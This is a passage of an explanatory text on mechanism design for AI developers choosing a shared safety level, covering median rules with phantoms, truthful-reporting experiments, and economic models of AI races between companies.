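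|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest peak | 1 | 15 | 8 | 385.5 |
| Second-lowest peak | 2 | 12 | 7 | 200.3 |
| Median | 3 | 11 | 6 | 110.1 |
| Second-highest peak | 5 | 13 | 4 | 48.8 |
| Highest peak | 9 | 25 | 8 | 46.5 |
| Level with the lowest total cost | 7 | 19 | 6 | 40.9 |

The largest distance is the same at the lowest and highest peaks, but the total cost is more than eight times as high at the lowest. The highest peak has the largest sum of distances of any developer's peak, but also the lowest total cost.

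The lottery also has an expected total cost of 132.4, which is higher than the median's, because it selects a single check a quarter of the time. It is not even strategy-proof for developers with these costs. E would reduce its expected cost from 103.8 to 99.1 by reporting 11 instead of 9, because it gains more from a higher midpoint than it loses from two unnecessary checks.

A group with very unequal stakes therefore has a good reason to select the highest or second-highest peak, both of which are as strategy-proof as the median. However, selecting the highest lets one mistaken developer impose its level on everyone. If E's stake were 7 but it reported 9 because it overestimated the danger, the total cost would be 45.1 at level 9 and 23.5 at the median. Selecting the second-highest peak limits this risk, since at least two developers must want a level at least that high before the group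 adopts it.

### Choosing a rule from the distribution of stakes

If a group has some idea of how its members' stakes are likely to vary, it can work out which rule has the lowest expected total loss. *Optimal Voting Rules* (Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi, 2017) solves this problem for strategy-proof rules that treat participants equally and respect unanimity. It assumes that participants have private values and that their preferences are single-peaked and single-crossing, as they are for developers A to E.

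They also replaced phantoms with a more familiar procedure. The group goes through the levels from lowest to highest, voting at each one on whether to stop. The number of votes needed to stop can never rise from one level to the next. For five developers, it equals 5 minus the number of phantoms at or below that level. The majority needed for a further increase can therefore grow, whereas Bowen's votes on successive increments always use a simple majority.

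Some American states have similar rules. Gershkov and colleagues report that a simple majority of Nebraska's legislature can raise property taxes in line with consumer prices. Larger increases of up to 5% need three quarters of the votes, and anything higher needs a referendum.

A sincere developer votes to continue until the group reaches the developer's peak, and then votes to stop. If the others vote sincerely, it cannot gain by voting differently, even if it knows all their peaks. This guarantee is slightly weaker than strategy-proofness, because insincere voting might help if another developer voted erratically, for instance to stop at level 3 but to continue at level 4. A group that collects sealed reports and adds phantoms avoids this problem.

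The group finds the best majorities by working out what it could infer about its members' stakes from each possible vote. Suppose the five developers know beforehand only that each stake is equally likely to be 3, 6, 12, 40 or 700, independently of the others. At level 7, an eighth check would lower the total cost if the mean stake were above 256. Only developers with a stake of 700 would vote to continue. If one developer votes to continue, the expected mean stake is 152 and the group should stop, but with two such votes it rises to 289 and the group should continue.

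| Current level | Mean stake above which another check lowers total cost | Votes needed to continue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 4 at level 1, doubling with each level to 128 at level 6 | one |
| 7 | 256 | two |
| 8 | 512 | four |

This procedure is equivalent to placing phantoms at 7, 8, 8 and 9. In the constructed group, only E wants more than seven checks, so the outcome is level 7, which has the lowest total cost. Clarke's payments lead to the same level, but E must pay 8.85 units.

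Averaged over all the stakes the five developers might have had, the total cost is 37.4 under this rule, 40.1 if the group selects the highest peak and 94.8 if it selects the median. A fixed level of 7 with no vote would give a total cost of 40.9. Most of the improvement over the median therefore comes from knowing the distribution of stakes. The votes lower the cost by a further 3.5 by adjusting the level to the actual stakes.

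A mistaken estimate of the distribution can lead to a high total cost. If the group thought the largest possible stake was 70 instead of 700, the same calculation would place the phantoms at 4, 4, 5 and 5. With the true peaks of A to E, the rule would then choose level 4, at a total cost of 67.6. Developers have little experience of serious accidents with AI agents, so an error this large is quite possible.

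For large groups, Gershkov and colleagues found a simpler rule that works almost as well when participants' costs depend linearly on their stakes, as they do here. The majority needed to stop is the same at every level and equals the share of participants whose stakes are below the mean. When preferences depend on income, and incomes are about as unequal as in Western democracies, this majority is between 58% and 68%. Four of the five constructed developers have stakes below the mean, so the corresponding majority is 80%, which would stop the group at level 5, the second-highest peak.

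A single fixed majority works less well if stakes tend to rise and fall together, perhaps because they all depend on how capable the newest AI systems are. Gershkov and colleagues extended their method to such cases, where the best majorities can vary from level to level even in a very large group. They left open whether a lottery could do better, and how to find the best rule when participants would change their preferences after learning what others know.

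### A voice for people outside the group

The total costs above leave out the public. With the earlier hypothetical public stake of 5,000 included, the total would be 735 at the median level of 3, 80 at level 7 and 56 at level 10. The public submits no report, but the group can represent it with phantoms.

For example, four phantoms at 7 would make 7 the default. The group would leave it only if all five developers wanted more or all five wanted less. If they all wanted less, the group would adopt the highest of their peaks. Gershkov and colleagues similarly suggest that public bodies whose approval a decision needs can be seen as phantoms.

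They also give an example in which such a rule is better than any fixed majority. Voters choose among three options in a line. Each voter gains a little if their favourite wins and loses a lot if their least favourite wins, and the middle option is never anyone's least favourite. A rule that selects the middle option unless everyone agrees on one of the ends avoids all the large losses. Under any fixed majority, one of the ends sometimes wins even though some voters lose a lot from it.

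The total including the public is lowest at level 10, but even if the group put all four phantoms there, the outcome would be level 9, the highest peak. Reaching level 10 would take at least five phantoms there, so the group would have to give up efficiency among the developers to protect the public.

The main objection to using phantoms in this way is that someone has to choose them, and this choice may affect the result more than the developers' reports do. With four phantoms at 1, the constructed group would get level 1, at a total cost of 385.5 to the developers alone. Letting the developers vote on the phantoms once they know their own stakes would not solve this, because A, B and C would reject any set that led to a level above 3, and the group would end up with the median again.

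One reply is that the group still makes this choice if it uses the plain median, which is equivalent to placing two phantoms at each end of the scale. The plain median treats the developers equally but gives no weight to the public.

The group could also choose the phantoms before its members know their stakes. If each developer were equally likely to have any of the five stakes, its expected cost would be 19.0 under the median and 7.5 under the best rule, so all five would prefer the best rule. Real companies already know a good deal about their current positions, but they may know less about their positions in ten years, so they might find it easier to agree on phantoms that take effect later.

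A regulator could choose the phantoms instead, using its own estimate of the public's stake. The developers would still have no reason to misreport their peaks, but they would have a reason to influence the estimate. The estimate could also be wrong. *Learning-Augmented Mechanism Design* (2022) studies facility location when the designer has a prediction of the best location before anyone reports. It evaluates a rule by its consistency, which is its guarantee when the prediction is correct, and its robustness, which is its guarantee however wrong the prediction is.

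If the regulator puts all four phantoms at its prediction, the outcome is optimal when the prediction is correct and lies between the lowest and highest peaks. If the prediction is wrong, the largest distance is still at most twice the optimum. The developers' total cost has no such limit. A prediction of 12 would lead to level 9 and put it 5.5 units above its minimum, while a prediction of 1 would put it 345 units above. An unsure regulator should therefore err on the high side.

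The group could also vote on its own default. In *Semi-Flexible Majority Rules for Public Good Provision*, Gersbach and Tejada propose a two-stage procedure in which the first stage's result becomes the default for the second. The majority required depends on the proposal, and final approval needs a qualified majority. But Moulin's theorem does not show that such a procedure is strategy-proof, because the theorem requires phantoms that do not depend on what the participants say.

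The same problem arises if the group uses earlier reports to revise its phantoms every year. With four phantoms at 7, A can report 0 instead of 1 without affecting this year's level, and the false report may lead the group to lower next year's phantoms. Basing revisions on accident records would remove this incentive, but the developers might then have a reason to hide accidents.

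## Tests of truthful reporting, 2004 to 2026

The theorems about truthful reporting assume that each developer knows which safety level it wants and cares only about the level the group adopts. But a developer may need the others' evidence to know which level it wants, or may worry about who else will read its report. In laboratory experiments, people often misreport even when they know what they want and honesty would serve them best.

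### When a peak depends on others' evidence

Three hypothetical developers, X, Y and Z, have each tested how AI agents behave in an environment they share. Each test indicates a safety level between 0 and 12. All values are equally likely, and the results are independent. Each developer's peak is half its own result plus a quarter of each of the other two. X's result is 10, Y's is 8 and Z's is 0, and each developer sees only its own.

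X expects the other two results to average 6, so its best guess at its own peak is 8. But under the median rule, X does better by reporting 9. Its report decides the outcome only if it is the median. If the others reason the same way, this means one of them has a result above 10 and the other has a result below 10. Results above 10 average 11 and results below 10 average 5, so in this case X expects its peak to be 0.5 × 10 + 0.25 × (11 + 5) = 9.

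By the same reasoning, a developer with result s reports 0.75s + 1.5. Y reports 7.5 instead of its best guess of 7, and Z reports 1.5 instead of 3. This formula follows from the equilibrium that Grüner and Kiel found in *Collective decisions with interdependent valuations* (2004).

The group adopts 7.5. If the developers had shared their results, they would have found that their peaks were 7, 6.5 and 4.5, so all three would have preferred level 7 to 7.5. A further vote would not reveal the problem. *Voting with Interdependent Values* (Gershkov, Kleiner and colleagues, 2022) shows that the equilibrium outcome of the median rule also beats every other level in a pairwise majority vote, provided that the voters still know only their own results.

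It is hard to measure how much members of real committees rely on one another's information. Gershkov and colleagues cite a study of the US Federal Reserve's twelve-member interest-rate committee. The study estimated that the chairman, in forming his preferred policy, gave a weight of only 0.15 to 0.20 to his own information and the rest to the other members'. AI developers compete with one another and may be less willing to adjust to others' views, but they seem unlikely to give their own information a weight of 1, as private values require, when none of them understands the danger well.

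The group could instead ask X, Y and Z for their test results, calculate their peaks from these and adopt the median, 6.5. X would then gain by reporting a result of 12 instead of 10, because this would raise Y's calculated peak to 7, X's preferred level, and make it the median. Gershkov and colleagues prove more generally that if results can take many values and developers give some weight to one another's results, no rule without payments can always select the informed median peak and also make honesty the best policy, even for a developer that expects everyone else to be honest.

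The problem disappears if the developers' information is very simple. Suppose a test can point only to 0 or 12, and X and Y get 12 while Z gets 0. The peaks are 9, 9 and 6, and the group adopts 9. X and Y already have their favourite level. Z would prefer a lower level, but the only false report it could make is 12, which would lead the group to adopt 12. This works only if the developers know nothing more detailed, so reducing detailed results to pass or fail would not give the same guarantee.

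Payments help only under similar conditions. *Ex Post Strategy-Proofness* (Feng and Wu, 2026) examines when payments can make honest reporting best for everyone, whatever the others know and report. In its main example, each of two bidders has private information, called a type, that runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/K. A good is worth θ + βθ′ to a bidder of type θ when the other bidder's type is θ′.

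The same reasoning applies to two developers deciding whether to add a check. Suppose that, given the other's report, a developer gets the check if it reports θ but not if it reports one step lower. A developer of type θ must be willing to pay for the check even if the other's type is 0, so the price cannot exceed θ. A developer one step lower must be unwilling to pay even if the other's type is 1, so the price must be at least θ − 1/K + β. Both conditions can hold only if β is at most 1/K. With β at 0.2, that allows at most five steps. With six or more, reporting can stay honest only if a developer's own report has no effect on whether it gets the check.

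Independent testing would avoid much of this difficulty. If a laboratory that all three developers trust published the test results, X could not exaggerate its results, and each developer would know its own peak. The median rule would then be strategy-proof again and select 6.5.

### Medians and averages with shared evidence

Grüner and Kiel also compared the median rule with averaging. The average uses every report, including the extreme ones, which helps when each report contains evidence that matters to everyone. But averaging also leads developers to exaggerate. If X, Y and Z could report any number, including negative ones, they would report 12, 9 and −3 under the average rule, because each chooses its report so that the average it expects equals the peak it expects.

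Grüner and Kiel found that the median is better when developers depend little on one another's information, and the average is better when they depend on it heavily. The table shows this for X, Y and Z before they know their test results, with each developer's loss equal to the squared distance between the outcome and its peak. The total loss is then lowest at the mean of the three results, so the table gives the expected squared distance from that mean.

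| Weight on a developer's own result | Median | Average, any report allowed | Average, best symmetric limits on reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (all want the same level) | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1/2 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 1 (private values) | 1.60 | 16.00 | 0.64 |

The first two rules do equally well at a weight of about 0.49. *Continuous decisions by a committee* (Rosar, 2015) shows that the average beats the median for any number of participants and any degree of interdependence, if information is uniformly distributed and a planner chooses the best set of allowed reports. The last column illustrates this result. For a weight of one half, the group would accept only reports from 1.5 to 10.5, so X would report 10.5 and Z would report 1.5. This limits the harm from exaggeration while still using some of their information.

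Rosar's result is a good argument for averaging if the group values good decisions more than honest reports. But the planner needs to know how the test results are distributed, and so do the developers to work out how far to exaggerate. The table also relies on distance, which is a poor measure for developers such as E.

Discarding the highest and lowest reports before averaging doesn't stop exaggeration. With reports limited to between 0 and 12, the original five developers would all still misreport their peaks, giving 0, 0, 0, 12 and 12, as they do when all five reports count. Discarding one report from each end lowers the average from 4.8 to 4, which is closer to the median peak of 3.

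### Votes that reveal evidence

A group can also let its members learn from one another as they vote. The order of the votes then matters, though it doesn't under private values. Suppose again that each test result is either 0 or 12, and that X, Y and Z must choose among levels 0, 3 and 12. If all three results are 0, everyone wants level 0. If two are 0 and one is 12, the majority's peak is 3.

Voting on whether to go up one level at a time, starting from level 0, fails here. A developer whose result is 0 does not yet know what the others found. If such developers vote to stay, the group stops at 0 even when two of them would want 3 if they knew the third developer's result. If they vote to go higher, the group leaves level 0 even when all three want to stay there. Gershkov and colleagues prove that no other way of voting solves this, because the first vote may decide the outcome before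 it has revealed enough about the developers' results.

The proposed procedure starts with a vote between the two extreme levels and eliminates the loser. The group then votes on the two most extreme remaining levels, and repeats this until only one is left. In the example, developers first vote for whichever of 0 and 12 matches their own result. From a count of two to one, all three learn how their results are split, and they settle on 3 in the later votes. The group must announce the count because the winning level alone would not distinguish a two-to-one vote from a unanimous one.

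In a larger group, an informal poll before the vote could serve the same purpose. Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) tested such a poll in an experiment modelled on jury decisions. Each subject received a private clue about the truth and earned 50 cents if the group decided correctly and five cents otherwise. More than 90% revealed their clue in the poll, and at least 84% then voted in line with the poll's result. But the subjects all wanted the same outcome, whereas X, Y and Z want different ones, and X would have a reason to overstate its test result in a poll.

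### Laboratory tests of payment schemes

Strategy-proof rules have a mixed record in laboratory experiments, even under private values, where the theorems apply. Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007) cite experiments in which very few subjects revealed their true valuations. Some tested Clarke's payments, and others tested second-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so bidding one's true value is always best. According to Saijo (2004), in *Design Science*, people usually bid more than the good was worth to them.

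Part of the explanation may be that a false report often costs nothing. Under Clarke's payments, the five constructed developers choose level 7 and E pays 8.85 units whether E reports its true stake of 700 or any other stake between 579 and 1,219. A could report a stake of 500 instead of 3 without changing the level or paying anything. D could also report 100 instead of 40 without changing the level. But if A and D both made these false reports, the group would choose level 8.

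This indifference also allows bad equilibria, since honesty is always a best report but many false reports can be equally good. Suppose J would lose 1 unit from an additional check and K would gain 3, so they should add it. Under Clarke's payments, J might claim a loss of 10 while K claims no gain. They would not add the check, and neither could do better by changing its report alone. K could get the check only by claiming a gain of more than 10, and would then pay 10 for something worth 3.

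Saijo and colleagues call a rule secure if every equilibrium gives the same desired outcome as honest reporting. One version of Groves's payments is secure when preferences are single-peaked. Suppose two developers adopt the average of their reports, and payments make each bear its own loss plus the other's loss, as calculated from the other's report. Losses are again squared distances. If one developer's peak is 4 and the other reports 8, an honest report leads to level 6 and gives the first developer a combined loss of 4 + 4 = 8. If it reports 6 instead, the level is 7 and its combined loss is 9 + 1 = 10. Misreporting by d levels raises a developer's combined loss by d²/2, whatever the other reports, so honest reporting by both is the only equilibrium.

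*Secure Implementation Experiments* (Cason, Saijo and colleagues, 2006) tested two strategy-proof payment schemes, one with many equilibria and a "secure" one with a single equilibrium. Subjects played in pairs and chose from payoff tables, so they did not have to understand the payment formulas. They chose the dominant strategy at clearly different rates under the two schemes. Saijo's summary is that the secure scheme worked and the other did not.

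The experiment did not test the median rule, but that rule has the same kind of bad equilibrium as the scheme that did poorly. If all five developers reported level 1, no single developer could change the outcome, and the total cost would be 385.5. It seems unlikely that companies with such different stakes would all report the same low level, but an established industry norm could lead them to do so.

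Choosing suitable phantoms can prevent this. With all four phantoms at 7, the only equilibrium outcome for the constructed group is 7. Any lower level would require all five reports to be below 7, and E would gain by raising its report. Any higher level would require all five to be above 7, and A would gain by lowering its report. Bad equilibria are still possible in groups whose peaks are all on the same side of the default.

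Saijo doubts that mechanisms based on reported preferences will ever be practical, because a full description of anyone's preferences could contain unlimited detail. This objection is weaker against median-type rules, which need only one number from each participant. He also reports that a payment scheme designed by Groves and John Ledyard, which is not strategy-proof, converged to equilibrium only after the same subjects had used it several hundred times. A group of developers that sets its safety level once a year would need several hundred years to use the scheme that often.

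Groups that decide by discussion alone may also end up near the middle of their members' preferences. Ambrus, Greiner and Pathak (2015) studied groups that chose between lotteries after free discussion, and found that the median member had a significant influence on the choice, as did some other members. Developers that reject a formal rule might therefore reach a similar safety level by negotiating, although we cannot learn from such an experiment what happens when one member has far more at stake than the rest.

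### Making honesty easy to recognise

Even without bad equilibria, participants may not see that honesty is best. In 2017, the economist Shengwu Li proposed a stricter requirement, obvious strategy-proofness. It requires that whenever a participant chooses between an honest action and a dishonest one, the worst possible outcome of honesty is at least as good as the best possible outcome of lying. A participant can then see that honesty is best without working out what everyone else might do.

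Li tested the idea in the laboratory with two kinds of auction. In an ascending auction, the price rises until only one bidder remains. A bidder who leaves early gets nothing, and one who stays until the price reaches their true value can never lose money, so the auction meets the stricter requirement. A sealed-bid second-price auction is also strategy-proof but does not meet that requirement. Li's subjects played the dominant strategy more often in the ascending auction.

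The median rule fails Li's test. If D honestly reports 5, the outcome could be 1, because the others might all report 1. If D falsely reports 12, the outcome could be 5. To see that the false report cannot help, D has to compare the two reports for each set of reports the others might make.

Asking "one level higher?" makes the decision look simpler but does not fix this problem. Suppose the group starts at level 1 and goes up until at least three of the five want to stop. C, whose peak is 3, should vote to continue at levels 1 and 2. But if C votes honestly at level 1, the others could take the level to 9, which is worse for C than the best possible outcome of falsely voting to stop there, a final level of exactly 3.

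The rule that selects the highest peak does meet the requirement if the group starts at level 9 and goes down. At each level, the operator asks the developers one at a time whether to stop there, and stops at the first yes. If C says yes at 9, the group gets 9. If C says no, it can still stop the group at 3, so the outcome will lie between 3 and 9, and C likes all of these levels at least as much as 9. At level 3, C says yes and gets its favourite. In the constructed group, E stops the process immediately.

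Arribillaga, Massó and Neme (2020) identified which generalised median rules are obviously strategy-proof. Suppose a rule treats the five developers equally and uses four phantoms, and every developer's peak is one of two neighbouring levels. If the first developer whose answer matters cannot force either level alone, the others could still bring about its less preferred level after an honest answer and its preferred level after a lie, so the rule is not obviously strategy-proof. A single developer must therefore be able to force one of the two levels. This must hold for every pair of neighbouring levels, which is possible only if all four phantoms are at the same level. Only nine of the 495 ways to place the phantoms meet this condition.

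This group loses very little under the restriction. With all four phantoms at 7, the operator first asks each developer in turn whether it wants to go up, go down or stay. The level changes from 7 only if all five want to move in the same direction, and then it moves one step at a time until someone objects. A developer that wants a lower level can safely say so, because the outcome will be either 7 or a level it prefers to 7.

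This rule gives an average total loss of 37.7 over all the stakes the developers might have, compared with 37.4 under the best strategy-proof rule. If the group has a reasonable estimate of the stakes, the additional 0.3 units seems worth accepting for a rule that every participant can easily understand. However, the rule assumes private values, and the operator's questions may reveal too little for developers that need to learn from one another.

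### Reports with other readers

The theorems also assume that a report affects outcomes only through the safety level. But a regulator may treat a low report as a sign of carelessness, and investors may treat a high one as a sign of unusual danger or cost. A rival could use the report to estimate what the developer plans to release.

Such concerns have a strong effect under the median rule, because most false reports don't change the level. A could report 3 instead of 1 to look more responsible, and the median would stay at 3. E might fear that a report of 9 could later be used in court as evidence that it knew three checks were too few. It could also report 3 without changing the level. If all five developers reported 3, the group would still adopt the same level, but would learn nothing about their different stakes.

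C's own report sets the median, so a false report raises C's cost, but only slightly. Reporting 4 would add 0.25 units, so C would gain overall if appearing cautious brought it any larger benefit. That report would also cut E's cost from 90.50 to 47.75. If C instead reported 2 to reassure its investors, its own cost would rise by 0.5 units and E's would almost double, from 90.50 to 177. Outside pressure on one developer can therefore greatly help or harm another.

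The problem is smaller, but does not disappear, when a false report lowers the developer's own payoff. In the secure scheme for two developers, a misreport of d levels lowers the developer's payoff by d²/2. If an outside reader rewards each additional reported level with a benefit worth g, the developer exaggerates by g levels. Small outside rewards therefore produce small distortions, whereas under the median rule even a tiny reward can change a report by many levels if the report does not affect the outcome.

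Sealed reports may protect better. If the operator publishes only the chosen level, 3, outsiders learn that at least three developers reported 3 or less and at least three reported 3 or more, but not which ones. A public vote on each level would reveal much more. But secrecy conflicts with learning, because the procedure Gershkov and colleagues propose works only if the group announces how many members voted each way. A group could publish independently checked evidence about the dangers and keep its members' preferred levels confidential.

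Participants also reveal less when they answer fewer questions. Carrasco and Fuchs (2008) describe a procedure in which two participants with private values each say whether their value is below or above the midpoint of the possible range. If their answers match, they discard the other half and repeat the question until their answers differ. Suppose B and D use this procedure on a scale from 0 to 12 and adopt the midpoint when their answers differ. Both values are below 6, so they continue with the range from 0 to 6. B's value is below 3 and D's is above it, so they adopt 3. An observer would learn only that B wants less than 3 and D wants between 3 and 6.

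Reports can also affect the group's later decisions. Gershkov and colleagues describe a model by Thomas Piketty in which people vote in two rounds and the first vote reveals preferences that matter for the second. Piketty concluded that voting systems should help people communicate, for instance by holding two rounds. A first round also helps developers communicate, but it gives them an incentive to misreport when the group uses those reports to revise its phantoms.

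## AI races and agreements that members can leave, 2006 to 2026

Every rule for choosing a shared safety level assumes that the developers will use that level. A developer that dislikes the result may leave the group and set its own level. Whether it gains by leaving depends on how much of the risk from one company's agents falls on the others.

If developers A to E give up their review service, each pays for checks on its own agents. Each developer's agents take a fifth of the dangerous actions, so its own checks remove only a fifth as much of its risk as before. A and B run no checks, C runs one, D runs two and E runs seven. Together they miss 55% of dangerous actions, and their total cost is about 430, compared with 110 at the median level of 3 and 41 at level 7. E bears 393 of the total, although it checks its own agents thoroughly.

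In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues give the usual explanation for too little safety. Markets may under-provide AI safety because a company pays the full cost of its safety measures but cannot capture all their benefits, and because each company can rely on the others' efforts. Blomquist and colleagues add that a participant with enough resources and enough to gain may provide a public good whatever the others do. E is such a participant, but it can check only its own agents.

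### Weakest-link goods

If a dangerous plan can succeed through whichever company's agents face the fewest checks, the lowest safety level in the group determines everyone's risk. Economists call this kind of safety a weakest-link good, after a 1983 article by Jack Hirshleifer. According to Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), Hirshleifer found that people voluntarily provide considerably more of a weakest-link good than of an ordinary public good.

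In one example, five developers each have a stake of 12. If a check bought by any one of them protected all five, no one would pay for a fourth check, although their total cost would be lowest with five checks. If safety is instead a weakest-link good, every developer must pay for its own further check to lower the risk. Total cost is then lowest at three checks each, which is also what each developer wants if the others do the same. A developer can't rely on the others' checks, because if it runs fewer, it raises its own risk as well as theirs.

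The result is much worse with unequal stakes. None of the developers A to E would run more checks than the least careful one, because the extra checks would achieve nothing, and A would never run more than one. Everyone running one check is an equilibrium, with a total cost of 385.5. The minimum rule, which is the median with every phantom at the bottom of the scale, would also set the level at one check.

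It is also an equilibrium for no developer to run checks, because checks by one developer alone would be useless. Moving from there to level 1 would save the group 375.5 units. The developers would only need to trust one another to move together, since none of them would gain by going back. Moving to level 3 or 7 requires something to stop A from returning to level 1.

### Racing to finish first

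A developer with fewer checks may also win business from its rivals or reach a valuable discovery before them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report that became a journal article in 2016, models this incentive to cut checks as a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

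A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by 1/μ times that amount. Winning instead of letting an equally safe rival win is worth s × e. The team also becomes more likely to cause a disaster if it wins, which it does with probability 1/n. These effects balance when

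s = μ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if this is above 1. More teams and greater enmity therefore reduce safety, while a greater role for capability increases it. With five teams, μ = 2 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 60%. If enmity falls by half, the chance falls to 20%.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take more risks when they know one another's capabilities. The chances of disaster below are for μ = 2 and e = 1.

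| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows a rival is close behind has a strong reason to skimp on safety. Sharing incident records is therefore risky, because the records may reveal how capable an AI system is as well as how dangerous it is. An independent laboratory could publish only the information about the danger.

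Adding teams can reduce the danger in this model. If teams know only their own capabilities, a winner takes risks only when its capability is low, which is rare for the best of many teams. With μ = 6 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

### Polborn's model

In the race described by Armstrong and colleagues, only the winner's safety matters. In Polborn's model, which combines competition with a weakest-link good, the least careful player determines whether there is a catastrophe. Each of N players chooses x_i, which measures how loosely it restrains its technology, so a higher x_i is less safe. There is a catastrophe if any player exceeds a critical value that nobody knows in advance. F(x) is the probability that this value is at or below x, so the risk of catastrophe is F(x_max), where x_max is the highest x_i.

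If there is no catastrophe, the players compete for a prize, and looser restraints give a player a stronger technology. Player i's expected payoff is

U_i = [1 − F(x_max)] × x_i^α / (x_1^α + … + x_N^α) × π_i − F(x_max)

The fraction is the player's chance of winning, or its share of the prize if the players divide it. The exponent α measures how strongly the contest favours the player with the best technology. Everyone has almost the same chance when α is close to zero, but a player with even a slight lead is nearly certain to win when α is very large. A catastrophe is worth −1 to every player, surviving without winning is worth 0, and winning is worth π_i.

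The value of π_i reflects a player's risk tolerance. A player with π_i = 0.5 would accept one chance in a hundred of catastrophe for two chances in a hundred of winning. Polborn illustrates π_i = 0 with Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project. Compton recalled that when he heard a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, he thought it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk the end of mankind. He later agreed to proceed if the probability was below about three in a million, which implies a small but positive π_i.

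Polborn first shows that all players choose the same level of looseness, x, in any pure-strategy equilibrium (one in which nobody chooses at random). Suppose one player is more careful than another. If it loosens its restraints slightly, the risk of catastrophe stays the same, because someone else is still looser, but its chance of winning rises. Any player that values winning at all therefore gains by loosening, however much it fears a catastrophe.

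Only the player with the highest π, the one that values winning most, affects which of these levels are equilibria. Suppose all players are at x and one considers a looser level y. Its gain is π_i times the increase in its chance of both surviving and winning, and its loss is F(y) − F(x). That increase and the loss are the same for every player, so if the move does not benefit the player with the highest π, it benefits no one. A group of four very cautious developers and one reckless one therefore has the same equilibria as a group of five equally reckless ones.

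To see how loose the common level must be, suppose a player at the common level x loosens its restraints by 1%. Its chance of winning, if there is no catastrophe, rises by about α × (N − 1)/N² percentage points. Let ε(x) be the survival elasticity, the percentage by which the probability of avoiding a catastrophe falls when restraints loosen by 1%. For instance, if that probability falls from 0.600 to 0.588, a drop of 2%, the elasticity is 2. A catastrophe costs the player 1 + π/N, because it loses both its survival and its expected prize. The player has no reason to loosen its restraints slightly if

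(N − 1)/N² × π/(1 + π/N) × α ≤ ε(x)

where π belongs to the most reckless player. With π = 0.5 and α = 1, the left side is 0.10 for two players and 0.073 for five. If F rises in proportion to x, the lowest risk of catastrophe that satisfies the condition is 9.1% for two players and 6.8% for five.

Polborn concludes that two competitors are the worst case as long as π is at most 1. With more competitors, a small improvement in one's technology is less likely to be decisive, while a catastrophe that destroys everyone is just as bad for each of them. In an ordinary pollution problem, by contrast, more participants usually do more harm because each bears a smaller part of the damage.

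Strong competition can outweigh even a great fear of catastrophe. With π = 0.1, every player considers a catastrophe ten times as bad as winning is good. Even then, if α = 30, the lowest risk that satisfies the condition is 42% for two players and 32% for five. With a large enough α, the only equilibrium is no restraint.

However, the condition covers only small changes, and a player can gain more from a large one. In the last example with five players, a player that loosened its restraints by 10% would raise its chance of winning from 20% to 81% if there were no catastrophe. That gain would outweigh the added risk, so the level with a 32% risk is not an equilibrium. Large changes stop being worthwhile only when the risk reaches about 38%. Five players are still safer than two, but by much less than the condition implies.

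It is always an equilibrium for no player to show restraint, however many players there are, because one careful player cannot reduce the risk. Polborn cites Hirshleifer's argument that players would naturally coordinate on the safest equilibrium, and notes that they would reach it if they moved one after another. An unenforced agreement could help them reach that equilibrium, but they would need to change the incentives to become any safer than that.

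### Whether fewer companies would help

A year later, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reached a different conclusion about the number of competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* studies companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that could do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Each company divides scarce resources between speed and safety. When a fixed total of resources is split among more companies, more of it goes into speed, and AGI is more dangerous if it arrives.

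Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that once the number of companies exceeds a critical level, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she works, that a catastrophe would affect a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the danger reverses at the same critical number of companies. With few companies, more resources can make AGI safer because the companies also spend more on safety. Policies that can help in some circumstances include mergers, limits on resources and a cautious public project. One company could also help by credibly committing to move more slowly, since its rivals should then slow down too.

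The models give different results for the number of players because their assumptions differ. In Polborn's earlier model, players lose nothing directly by showing restraint, and whether a catastrophe happens depends on the least restrained player. In the later model, safety and speed compete for the same resources. AI developers face both problems, so a group should not count on either mergers or new entrants to make an agreement unnecessary.

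*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a more general reason why fear of a catastrophe may not slow a race. Suppose the first company to deploy a system causes a catastrophe with probability p, at a cost of L to every company, and otherwise wins a prize V. If a company expects a rival to deploy unless it does so first, it compares

(1 − p) × V − p × L with − p × L

The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same whether a company deploys first or waits, so it doesn't affect the choice. If the probability of catastrophe is p = 0.9, the prize is V = 10 and the loss is L = 100, deploying first is worth −89 and waiting is worth −90. The company therefore deploys, even though both options are terrible. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* recommends either making each company privately liable for unsafe deployment or sharing the prize to reduce the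 gain from being first.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) also emphasizes the role of the prize. Its illustrative scenario has three companies and a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. If outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, the chance would fall to about 40%. The paper presents these figures as scenario inputs, not estimates. In every case it reports, removing the contest between the companies as the first step closes most of the gap between racing and coordination.

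Some races need no agreement. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) simulated developers that copy whichever strategies earn the most. Ignoring safety makes a developer s times as fast but exposes it to a setback with probability p. In a short race for a large prize, two unsafe developers do better than two safe ones if s × (1 − p) is greater than 1. When s is 1.5, this is true for p below 0.33, while for p above 0.78 unsafe development is so risky that developers avoid it anyway. Only between these values do developers tend to ignore safety even though they would be better off if all were safe. This calculation counts only the developers' own benefits, so if a setback also harms the public, safety can be worth enforcing at a lower p.

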